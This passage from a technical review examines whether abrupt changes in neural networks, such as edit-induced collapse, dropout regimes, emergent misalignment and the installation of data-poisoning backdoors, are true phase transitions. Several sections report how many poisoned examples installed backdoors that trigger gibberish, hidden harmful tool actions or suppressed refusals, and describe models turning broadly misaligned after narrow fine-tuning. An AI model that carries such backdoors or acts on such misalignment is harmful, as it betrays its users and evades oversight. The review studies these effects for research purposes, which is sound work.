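Given this result, there is probably no critical number of ROME edits. Suppose that one fact in 500 disables the model when edited, regardless of earlier edits. A series of edits would then have an 18% chance of ending within 100 edits and a 14% chance of lasting beyond 1,000. Chance alone could therefore produce the wide range that Gupta and colleagues observed.

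The number of edits is also a misleading measure of how far the weights have moved. An edit usually moves them only slightly, but occasionally one moves them hundreds of times farther. The damage might look gradual if it were plotted against distance from the original weights. A baseline method supports this reading. It fine-tuned the same layer with a cap on how far each edit could move the weights, and the model rapidly forgot earlier edits but did not suddenly collapse. Without the cap, the model deteriorated immediately.

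MEMIT is a better candidate for a threshold in accumulated change. The edit that ruined the model at the end of a long series did not ruin a fresh model, so the earlier edits must have made the model vulnerable. The edited layers moved gradually away from their original weights for about 1,400 edits, and then the distance spiked at the same points as the forgetting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an edited layer eventually becomes so different that the rest of the network can no longer use its output. This could explain why the model fails at a certain distance, but not why the distance suddenly grows. Perhaps MEMIT calculates a larger and less accurate edit when the model is already distorted, and that edit distorts the model further.

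The scoring is unlikely to have created these collapses, because the weights jumped at the same points as the scores. The four series of ROME edits also provide some replication. However, the study compared only two model sizes and did not measure whether the collapse was steeper in the larger one. It also did not test for hysteresis by undoing edits after a collapse to see when the lost abilities returned.

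MEMIT raised the limit from at most about 1,000 edits with ROME to about 1,400, and edited models forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits. With MEMIT, GPT-J kept its performance on the ordinary tasks for most of the series, but GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before the sudden forgetting began. Both methods date from 2022, so these limits may not apply to newer editors.

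### Removing neurons at random

Pruning shrinks a network by removing neurons or connections. Networks usually tolerate some pruning, but they stop working if too little is left. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* tested whether this failure is a phase transition in the physics sense. Few studies of pruning or any other intervention have tested for this.

The experimenters trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and removed neurons by dropout, which switches off each hidden neuron with probability p and multiplies the output of the others by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average signal the same. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to stop neurons from depending too heavily on one another. The experimenters varied p separately in training and evaluation, which gave them two control parameters, p_train and p_eval. They used the number of training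 images, N, as the system size and varied it from 10,000 to 60,000. For each setting, they averaged over 20 trained networks and 100 random choices of neurons to switch off per network.

The loss on test images followed a power law, N^a, and the sign of the exponent a separated three regimes:

- When both dropout rates were low, a was negative, so more training data reduced the loss. The study calls this regime eumentia.
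- When training dropout was low but evaluation dropout was high, a was positive, so more training data increased the loss. This is dementia, in which the network has learned but cannot cope with the missing neurons.
- When training dropout was high, a was close to zero. In this regime, amentia, the network never learned properly and more data made little difference.

With p_eval fixed at 0.7, for example, a was positive for p_train below about 0.25, negative between about 0.25 and 0.7, and near zero above that. Some dropout in training therefore made a network better able to withstand losing neurons later.

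Overconfidence may explain the seemingly odd result that damaged networks trained on more data had a higher loss. The loss penalises a wrong answer more heavily when the network is sure of it, and networks trained on more data may be surer of their answers. Accuracy, which ignores confidence, hardly changed with N in this regime.

### Does the pruning transition sharpen?

At a training dropout of 0.1, the loss curves for different values of N crossed near p_eval = 0.60. The experimenters then compared two formulas for how the transition narrows as N grows. In the ordinary formula, the width is proportional to N^(−1/ν). The other formula comes from the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, a continuous transition in certain two-dimensional magnets. With this formula, the width shrinks much more slowly, as (log N)^(−1/σ).

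The study favours the BKT form, partly because the ordinary formula fits only with an unusually large ν of about 8. But the two formulas make nearly identical predictions over this range. With the fitted ν = 8.1 and σ = 0.8, both predict that the width shrinks by a factor of 1.25 as N rises from 10,000 to 60,000. Their misfit scores were almost equal, at 26.6 for BKT and 27.4 for the ordinary formula. A score near 1 would mean the curves agreed within the measurement errors, so neither formula describes the data precisely. At higher training dropout, both scores exceeded 100.

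A simpler explanation could also account for most of the pattern. Suppose the exponent a rises smoothly through zero at a critical dropout p_c, so that a is roughly k(p_eval − p_c), where k is a constant. The loss is then proportional to

N^a = e^(k(p_eval − p_c) log N).

If nothing else varies much near p_c, the curves for all values of N cross there and become steeper in proportion to log N. This is the BKT formula with σ = 1. The fitted values of σ ranged from 0.8 to 1.1, with uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.4. The crossing and the data collapse may therefore show only that extra data gradually goes from helping to hurting.

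Even if the exponent varies smoothly, the transition would be sharp with unlimited data, because the loss would approach zero on one side of p_c and grow without limit on the other. But that conclusion assumes the power law holds far beyond the sixfold range of N in the experiment. At the sizes tested, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to the 10% expected from guessing, but too gradually for the experimenters to locate the critical point. The loss, which is continuous, revealed a boundary that the pass-or-fail accuracy score had obscured, which is the opposite of what happened with many emergent abilities.

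The three regimes appeared in networks with two to five hidden layers and 50 to 200 neurons per layer, although the boundaries between regimes moved. The boundary between networks that learned and networks that never did became sharper as the layers got wider. This suggests a second transition, with the number of neurons as the system size, but the study does not include a scaling analysis to test it.

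Reversing the change in p_eval would not reveal hysteresis, because dropout at evaluation does not change the weights. Switching the neurons back on restores the network exactly.

### A sudden turn during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice may begin to give harmful answers to harmless questions about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 fine-tuning datasets from research on emergent misalignment and related topics, and researchers had reported the effect for 41 of them. The subjects include insecure code, medical advice and aesthetic preferences.

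The claim that the change is abrupt comes from Turner and colleagues (2025), who used a rank-1 adapter. An adapter leaves a model's original weights W fixed and learns a small addition to them. In a rank-1 adapter, two vectors A and B define the addition, and a layer's output for an input x becomes Wx + B(A·x). A determines which inputs the adapter responds to. The adapter can change the output only along B, so researchers can follow the learned direction from one training step to the next.

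Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the 2025 result as a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. Inside the model, the transition was marked by a sudden turn in the adapter's direction within a narrow window of steps. To detect such a turn at step t, researchers measure the displacements from the adapter's position at t to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine similarity between these two displacements is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has completely reversed direction.

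Rao and colleagues repeated the setup with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-weight model, and 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. Every 25 steps, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

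The cosine similarity did spike near step 200 when they first trained on risky answers, but they found no correlation between the spike and the share of misaligned answers. In later phases of training, it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. They conclude that the turn is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

This comparison is limited because it uses two models, which need not have changed at the same step. The spike came from the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores came from a model with larger, rank-32 adapters in many places. The result still casts doubt on the turn as a general marker, but the turn and the change in behaviour may have coincided in the original experiment.

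### Whether the scoring creates the jump in misalignment

The cutoff for misaligned answers can make a gradual change look sudden, just as the yes-or-no classifier could for generated pictures. If alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, lowering the average from 75 to 60 raises the share of answers below 30 only from 0.1% to 2.3%. An equal drop from 45 to 30 raises it from 16% to 50%.

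*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that moving the cutoff between 50 and 90 changed the share of answers counted as misaligned, but the difference between models before and after fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The existence of misalignment in those experiments therefore did not depend on the exact cutoff, though its suddenness still might, since that depends on the steps between the start and end of fine-tuning.

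Rao and colleagues argue that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a measure that is smooth, though not necessarily calibrated. For fixed pairs of answers to the same question, it measures how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. On ten validation pairs, the average rise was 0.290 after training on bad medical advice, 0.296 for finance and 0.290 for sports. These models generated misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. The figures come from finished models, but an experimenter could record the same quantity every few steps of training. If it jumped along with the share of misaligned answers, the cutoff could not fully explain the jump.

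### Training back and forth

Rao and colleagues also ran something close to a test for hysteresis, training a model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. About 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky training hardly brought it back, which at first suggested that the model's behavior depended strongly on its past training.

The reason was that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again after realignment, and most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared. They saw similar trends with medical advice. A gap between the outward and return paths can therefore come from a difference between the two datasets, so a hysteresis test needs data that differ only in the property under study. The same applies to unlearning experiments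 that use one kind of text for forgetting and another for relearning.

Training time is also not the best control parameter for finding a phase transition, because a model might become misaligned suddenly during training even if final misalignment rises smoothly with the share of bad examples. Testing this requires training separate models on different mixtures. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models trained on bad advice alone with models that also received unrelated chat data. Adding the chat data slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but did not eliminate it, and the subject of the bad advice had a much larger effect. Two mixtures are too few to show whether misalignment would fade gradually or vanish suddenly at some share of bad data.

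### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. Many experiments use it to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally unless a trigger appears in its input. The number of poisoned examples is a convenient control parameter because experimenters can vary it while keeping the rest of training the same.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more clean text, as is normal. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and used three random seeds for each combination. The poisoned documents were designed to teach a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this effect by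 the rise in perplexity and counted a rise above 50 as noticeable.

The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but with 250 it took hold at every model size and the rise exceeded 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. If the share had determined whether the backdoor took hold, the largest model should have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

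The measure was continuous and the runs were repeated, but no run used between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the change could be a jump or a steady rise. The comparison across model sizes also gives little sign of a phase transition, which should be steeper in larger models. The backdoor developed similarly in small and large models as they were trained on more poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues sampled the number of examples more closely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. They summarised the results with the formula

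success rate = 0.86 n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. This is a smooth S-shaped curve in β. When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the formula shifts the curve by only about three examples. The distance over which the success rate climbs from 10% to 90% of its maximum stays at about 20 examples. With the size of the dataset as the system size, the curve moves slightly but does not become steeper, so it describes a crossover. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data as well.

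The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages after a trigger, raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. In another experiment, models needed more poisoned examples when each training step contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, the number of documents is partly a stand-in for the length of the update.

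### What denser sampling shows

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, demonstrates how a coarse sweep can create an apparent jump. He trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that had to recognise malicious prompts, with a backdoor that made it pass them as harmless. In a first sweep with one seed, the success rate was 2% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. He then filled in the gap using three seeds for each number:

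| Poisoned examples | Runs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 15 | 3 | 31% |
| 17 | 3 | 39% |
| 19 | 3 | 56% |
| 20 | 3 | 73% |
| 22 | 3 | 69% |
| 24 | 3 | 94% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% |

The sudden jump became a gradual rise. Success varied most between runs in the middle of this rise, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points at 22 examples. Each seed changed both the training order and the choice of poisoned examples, so either could have caused this variation. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, success reached 58% with five examples and was near its maximum by 15. The critical number of examples therefore fell as model size increased, although it hardly changed with size in the pre-training experiments.

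In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to use software tools, with a backdoor that added a hidden harmful action. They varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data independently across 161 training runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, whatever share of the data was poisoned, and installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

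The outcome near this boundary depended heavily on the random seed. With one combination of clean and poisoned data, four seeds gave success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses differed by less than 0.007. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of examples determines whether the backdoor installs, not how strong it becomes. That would fit outcomes falling into two separate clusters, as they would near a first-order transition, but four runs at one setting are too few to establish this. All the runs also used one model size, so they cannot show whether the boundary becomes sharper in larger models.

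A second boundary did depend on proportions. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The same dataset can therefore have one threshold for learning an action, which depends on the number of poisoned examples, and another for learning when to perform it, which depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

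### Limits of the constant-count rule

The thresholds in these experiments range from about 20 examples to about 1,000, so there is no universal critical number. The experiments differed in training method and in the difficulty of the behaviour. The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, trigger and clean data fixed, and found that different poisoned sets of the same size produced success rates from 3% to 80%. An experiment that varies the number of examples but tests only one set of each size could therefore show a jump because one set was particularly effective.

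*Phantom Transfer* (2026) contradicts the claim that only the absolute number of poisoned examples matters. In its tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000, so success followed the share. Results also vary irregularly across models. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor for misclassifying text was highly effective in models with 1, 4, 7, 12 and 70 billion weights but had a success rate of only 2% to 15% in one with 8 billion. Yet that model was the most susceptible to a different backdoor, which suppressed refusals.

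In later pre-training work, backdoor success rose steadily with model size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then turned them into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the backdoor succeeded on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion weights, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. The largest model's rate stayed above zero even when the poisoned share was 0.0005%.

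In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works, which makes small differences in the success rate per attempt look large. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, chances of 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% would produce the three results. Real prompts differ in how well they work, so the true averages could be higher. The rise with model size is compatible with Souly and colleagues' near-constant number. In their main experiments, larger models were also trained on more clean text, which could dilute the poisoned examples and offset any greater ability to learn from few of them.

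### Poisoning that degrades a model smoothly

Besides teaching a model one particular behaviour through a backdoor, poisoned data can reduce the general quality of its language. This damage appears to follow a smooth curve. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on data with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was approximately Cε^a, with a non-integer exponent a. At the same stage of training, both C and a were higher in larger models.

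This power law has no critical share of poisoned data, but its exponent is hard to explain. The gradient of the loss on clean text is zero at the weights that minimize it. A small share ε of poisoned data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, so if the loss is smooth, the damage should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove this under general conditions. An exponent other than 2 requires something that is not smooth.

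They propose that the source is rare but informative data. Suppose training limits the influence of any one example to a maximum τ. A low τ discards information from rare clean examples, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−b). A high τ lets poisoned examples do more harm, which causes an error proportional to ετ^c. Here b and c are positive constants. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(b+c)). Each is then proportional to ε^(b/(b+c)), and the loss, which grows with the square of the error, rises as ε^(2b/(b+c)). For example, if b and c are both 1, the rise in loss is proportional to ε.

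Halder and colleagues confirmed the predicted exponents in simulations of a simplified model. They suggest that limited training time could correspond to τ in language models, but this remains a hypothesis. The example shows that mathematics can be singular, meaning that it produces fractional powers, without any sudden change at a critical value.

### Undoing a backdoor

When Souly and colleagues continued training without poisoned data, backdoors from pre-training weakened slowly, and those that had started with almost perfect success rates weakened at different speeds. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples reduced success to nearly zero. The number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed depended on when they appeared in fine-tuning, which Souly and colleagues describe as path dependence.

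These results resemble hysteresis because reversing the effect of a small amount of poisoned data took much more clean data. But the two directions are not equivalent, because clean data that never contain the trigger do little to directly train the model to respond to it differently. Examples that pair the situation where the unwanted behaviour occurs with a correct response should work faster. In a related experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo had learned to answer in German after a trigger, and 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers were enough to weaken that behaviour substantially. A proper test for hysteresis would add and remove the same behaviour using matched examples.

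### Which control parameters unlearning shares

Sequential editing is the closest parallel to continual unlearning, because the control parameter in both is the number of successive requests. In both, the distance the weights have moved seems to explain the damage better than the number of requests does. Disabling edits suggest another check for unlearning. When a chain of removals collapses a model, researchers can apply the last request to the original model. If that model also collapses, the last request is enough to cause the collapse on its own. If it survives, the earlier removals must have contributed. For Tang and Khanna's chain, this would mean unlearning only the third batch of news articles.

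Some unlearning methods, such as UnAct and selective synaptic dampening, weaken selected neurons or weights. The fraction they weaken is a measure of update strength, and it corresponds to the fraction removed in pruning. The critical dropout rate of 0.60 would not apply directly to these methods, because they target specific neurons or weights, whereas dropout selects at random. However, experimenters could use the same design by weakening progressively larger fractions of the selected weights in networks trained on different amounts of data.

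The turn in the rank-1 adapter occurs during training, so its control parameter is the amount of training, which corresponds to the length of an unlearning update. As with the plateau in gradient ascent, a sudden change at one step does not necessarily mean that training has crossed a threshold.

The number of poisoned examples corresponds to the number of forget examples when the target is fixed. More examples help a model learn the same backdoor, just as they helped the methods in *RapidUn* remove one. A poisoning threshold is therefore the minimum number of examples needed to teach a behaviour, not a limit on how much a model can forget. Selective synaptic dampening similarly needed a minimum number of images.

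## Whether abrupt change is general

Sudden changes have turned up in networks that unlearn, lose training data, undergo a series of edits or learn a backdoor. Perhaps trained networks simply tend to change this way. The argument for that view has three premises and a conclusion:

- Jumps occur under many different interventions.
- They remain when researchers change the measure.
- They share a cause in how networks learn.
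- We should therefore expect a jump from an intervention that nobody has tested.

Many interventions can cause jumps, but the same intervention often causes a jump in one setup and a gradual change in another, so the type of intervention is not enough to predict a jump. Long series of ROME edits ended in a sudden collapse, while fine-tuning with a cap on each edit made the model forget without a sudden collapse. Lelle's backdoor seemed to switch on suddenly until he tested intermediate numbers of poisoned examples.

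The evidence on whether abruptness depends on the measure is also mixed. Some emergent abilities became gradual under a continuous score and others did not. Even the loss can change suddenly while something inside the network grows steadily. In the sparse parity task, a network receives a string of bits and must output whether the number of ones in a few fixed positions is odd or even. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier experiments on this task in which learning was abrupt, although a signal not visible in the loss curve had been growing gradually. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) likewise found that useful internal features built up before a network suddenly mastered a task.

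*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) fitted a single smooth power law to the losses of eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and found no transition in the losses. It does report a transition in how the models' capabilities vary together. A claim that a network changes abruptly is therefore incomplete unless the quantity that jumps is specified.

### Training that moves from one saddle point to the next

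The premise that abrupt changes share a cause has the most theoretical support. One theory attributes them to saddle points, which are weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass. Near a saddle point the gradient is small, so training slows and the loss barely changes. Once the weights move far enough away, the loss drops quickly until they approach the next saddle point.

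A network with two weights shows how this works. It multiplies its input by u and then by v, and it has to learn to multiply by s. If u and v start out equal, their product w = uv follows

dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.001, w takes 6.9 units of time to get halfway to its target, but only 2.2 to climb from 10% to 90% of it. If the weights start at 0.1, the climb takes just as long, but w reaches halfway after 2.3 units. Smaller starting weights thus lengthen the plateau and make the climb look more sudden. With starting weights of 0.001 and s = 2, w gets halfway in 3.6 units instead of 6.9, so a network with several such components learns the strongest first.

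*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to convolutional and attention-based networks. The paper proves that if training can come to rest at a solution in a small network, it can also come to rest at the same solution in a larger one, where it is usually a saddle point. Relatedly, two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer. At each drop in the loss, the network starts using one or a few more units. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2025) finds the same hierarchy in relatives of the Hopfield network.

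The plateaus have different causes in different networks. In linear networks they come from differences in strength between the components of the data, and the later plateaus vanish if all the components are equally strong. In a simplified attention layer they come from differences between the starting weights. For example, if two units grow according to dv/dt = v² from 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.083 when the first reaches 1. With more attention heads, the starting values are closer together and the plateaus are shorter. Larger networks of this kind therefore learn less abruptly, whereas a phase transition should get sharper with size.

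According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of training must start near weights that make the network act like a smaller one, and the path away from each saddle point must add only a few units at a time. Large random starting weights usually violate the first condition, and networks with tanh activations can violate the second. In simulations, the plateaus gradually shortened as the starting weights got larger.

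The analysis of training covers only two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deeper networks leave the first saddle point, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that establishing the pattern for all of training is an open problem.

These results describe learning from scratch, so they apply less directly to fine-tuning or pruning, which start from large, structured weights. The connection with unlearning is closer. When the forget term outweighs the retain term, the original weights can become a saddle point of the new objective. The distance from that point then grows exponentially, which produces the same plateau followed by a burst. After the burst, ordinary training approaches another resting point, while gradient ascent can carry the weights away indefinitely.

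### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory explains jumps that occur as the amount of data grows. It describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every set of weights a probability and updates them as it sees examples. A solution becomes more probable if its loss is low and if many nearby sets of weights work about as well. The local learning coefficient λ measures the second factor. Around a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If many weights can change without affecting the loss, λ is low and the solution counts as simple.

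With n examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy, approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss. Because log n grows slowly, a simple solution wins when there are few examples, and a more accurate but more complex one wins when there are many.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, applied the theory to a small network that squeezes six features into two numbers. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In another, all six form a hexagon. The pentagon has a λ of 7 and a squared error of 0.0687, and the hexagon has 8.5 and 0.0482. In their probability model, half the squared error counts as loss. If these were the only two solutions and the smaller terms of the free energy did not matter,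 the hexagon's probability would be:

| Examples | Probability of the hexagon |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 1,500 | 98.8% |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 500 examples, or half the critical number, so this is hardly a jump. But the formula implies that the relative width shrinks as the difference in λ grows. If the solutions differed by 150 instead of 1.5, the change would be at least a hundred times narrower relative to its location. A phase transition must sharpen in this way as the system grows, and here the difference in complexity plays the role of system size.

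Chen and colleagues experimentally confirmed the main transition predicted by the theory. During ordinary training of the same network, they saw the loss fall in steps while the estimated λ rose. They suggest that a Bayesian transition underlies each step. However, gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link as conjectural.

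In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) derived a similar trade-off by treating learning as data compression. A learner should switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once the feature shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the feature's own description. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks followed the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor.

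Both theories imply that removing data can reverse a switch. In the example above, a Bayesian learner that went from 1,500 examples to 500 would return to the pentagon. A trained network would return only if further training could move it from one solution to the other, which may take far longer than an unlearning run.

### Feature learning as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, found a true phase transition in networks simple enough to solve mathematically. Their network learns a target that is the sum of a linear term and a cubic term, both along a single direction in the input. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. In a large network, the probability of Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs and S is a function that does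 not grow with d. Nearly all neurons therefore have values of Φ near the minimum of S.

When there is little data or much noise, the lowest point is at Φ = 0 and the neurons ignore the special direction. At a critical value a second, equally low point appears near Φ = 1, and some neurons move there while the others stay behind. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in vapour. With still more data, all the neurons specialise. The control parameter is

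u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise, N the number of neurons and σ_a² a constant that sets the scale of the output weights.

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several scales, starting from 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they enlarged all three together, a sharp transition developed at a noise of about 0.18. At the starting sizes, this noise gives a u of 30.2, the critical value the theory predicts. The experiment therefore meets the requirement that the change sharpen with system size.

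The network's output changes less abruptly than its neurons. In a second model, which learns modular addition, the mixed stage lasts while the noise falls from 0.227 to 0.175. Over that range the error falls by 30%, with a kink at the start instead of a jump. A first-order transition inside a network can appear as a fairly gradual change in performance.

The theory also predicts the effect of removing data, because u depends only on n/σ² when everything else is fixed. At a noise of 0.17, the network in the first model is just past the transition, so removing about 6% of its examples should take it back below the critical value. But the theory assumes that training adds random noise to the updates and continues until the weights reach equilibrium, and most networks are not trained this way.

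### Induction heads

The standard example of a sudden change observed in a language model is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Alice Liddell" has appeared once and the model reads "Alice" again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of "Liddell". To make this possible, a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then looks for a position whose record matches the current token.

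Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed this process in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated λ throughout training and divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever λ briefly stopped changing. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. The heads that record the previous token formed in the third stage. The induction heads formed in the fourth, when the model also got better at using earlier text. Other random seeds gave similar stages.

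The induction head uses records supplied by an earlier head, and neither head is much use for this task without the other. The benefit therefore depends on both heads, much as the two-weight network depends on the product uv. This may be why the benefit appears late and quickly. If so, damage to either head should disable the whole mechanism.

These results support the idea that singular learning theory describes real training, but they do not show that each stage began abruptly. Hoogland and colleagues searched for the pauses on a logarithmic time axis, which compresses the later part of training. They also expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models.

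### Different causes of jumps

In all three theories, a network has several distinct solutions and tends to adopt the simpler ones first. Grokking and ungrokking fit this description, and so does the competition between facts and web text for a model's capacity.

Other jumps have different causes, as their remedies show. A numerical blow-up disappears with smaller steps. An overloaded Hopfield network can recall its patterns again if it has more neurons, but smaller steps would not help. A ROME edit that breaks even an unedited model is far too large, and capping its size would limit the damage. None of these failures requires one solution to become better than another. Some jumps in learning therefore share a cause, but jumps in general do not, so there is little reason to expect an untested intervention to behave the same way.

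### Smooth curves and selective searches

Researchers have also found smooth change in much of training, as in the Pythia losses. Viering and Loog reviewed how performance depends on the amount of training data for many kinds of learner. Many of the curves follow a power law or an exponential, and some get worse with more data. They conclude that no single model fits all the curves, which counts against any universal rule, including a rule that performance jumps.

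The dramatic cases may also be unrepresentative. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that earlier researchers usually chose a skill in advance and looked for sudden changes in it. This method can show that sudden changes occur, but not how common they are.

Their own method, POLCA, starts from the data instead. It splits the change in each token's loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, then groups tokens whose contributions change at similar times. In a small transformer that added three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss did not isolate the skill of carrying a digit. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry, compared with 97% in one of POLCA's groups. The method also found grammatical patterns in a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia.

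With POLCA, 36% of the groups in the arithmetic model had a "hidden breakthrough", meaning one that came after the overall loss had levelled off. But Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and even a very gradual curve has such a point. The 36% is therefore the share of groups that changed late, whether or not they changed abruptly.

### Smooth curves as sums of steps

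Smooth averages and sudden changes in single skills are compatible. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has a given unit or lacks it. It learns the most frequently used ones first, and their frequencies follow a power law,

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)),

where p_k is the share of examples that need skill k. After the network has learned n skills, the loss it could still eliminate is roughly proportional to n^(−α).

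Suppose that α is 1, so the frequencies fall as 1/k². The most common skill then accounts for 61% of the examples, the tenth for 0.6% and the fiftieth for 0.024%. Suppose also that the network needs 100 examples to learn any skill:

| Training examples | Skills learned | Avoidable loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 8.1% |
| 100,000 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 0.8% |

Each tenfold increase in data divides the remaining loss by about 3.2, which is a smooth power law. But the network cannot perform skill 50 at all until it has about 411,000 examples in total, and then it learns the skill fully all at once.

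Michaud and colleagues saw this pattern in networks trained on 500 sparse parity tasks with different frequencies. The average loss followed a power law, while each task required a rough minimum amount of data or network size. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat found that, during training with 64 such tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the fall for the median task. More frequent tasks generally came first.

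Language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it dropped at several. They suggest that tokens in the second group depend on many skills. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any smooth curve could be a sum of sufficiently small steps. A convincing test would have to identify the skills independently of the curves. The theory also fails for some frequency distributions. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that if frequencies fall as 1/k, the theory predicts no power-law improvement with model size, contrary to observation.

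The reverse is also possible. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites work in which an ability made of smoothly improving skills appears suddenly because the skills' success rates multiply, as token accuracies do in an exact-match score. A jump in performance on one task therefore doesn't prove that the task depends on a discrete skill.

### Removing one skill or many

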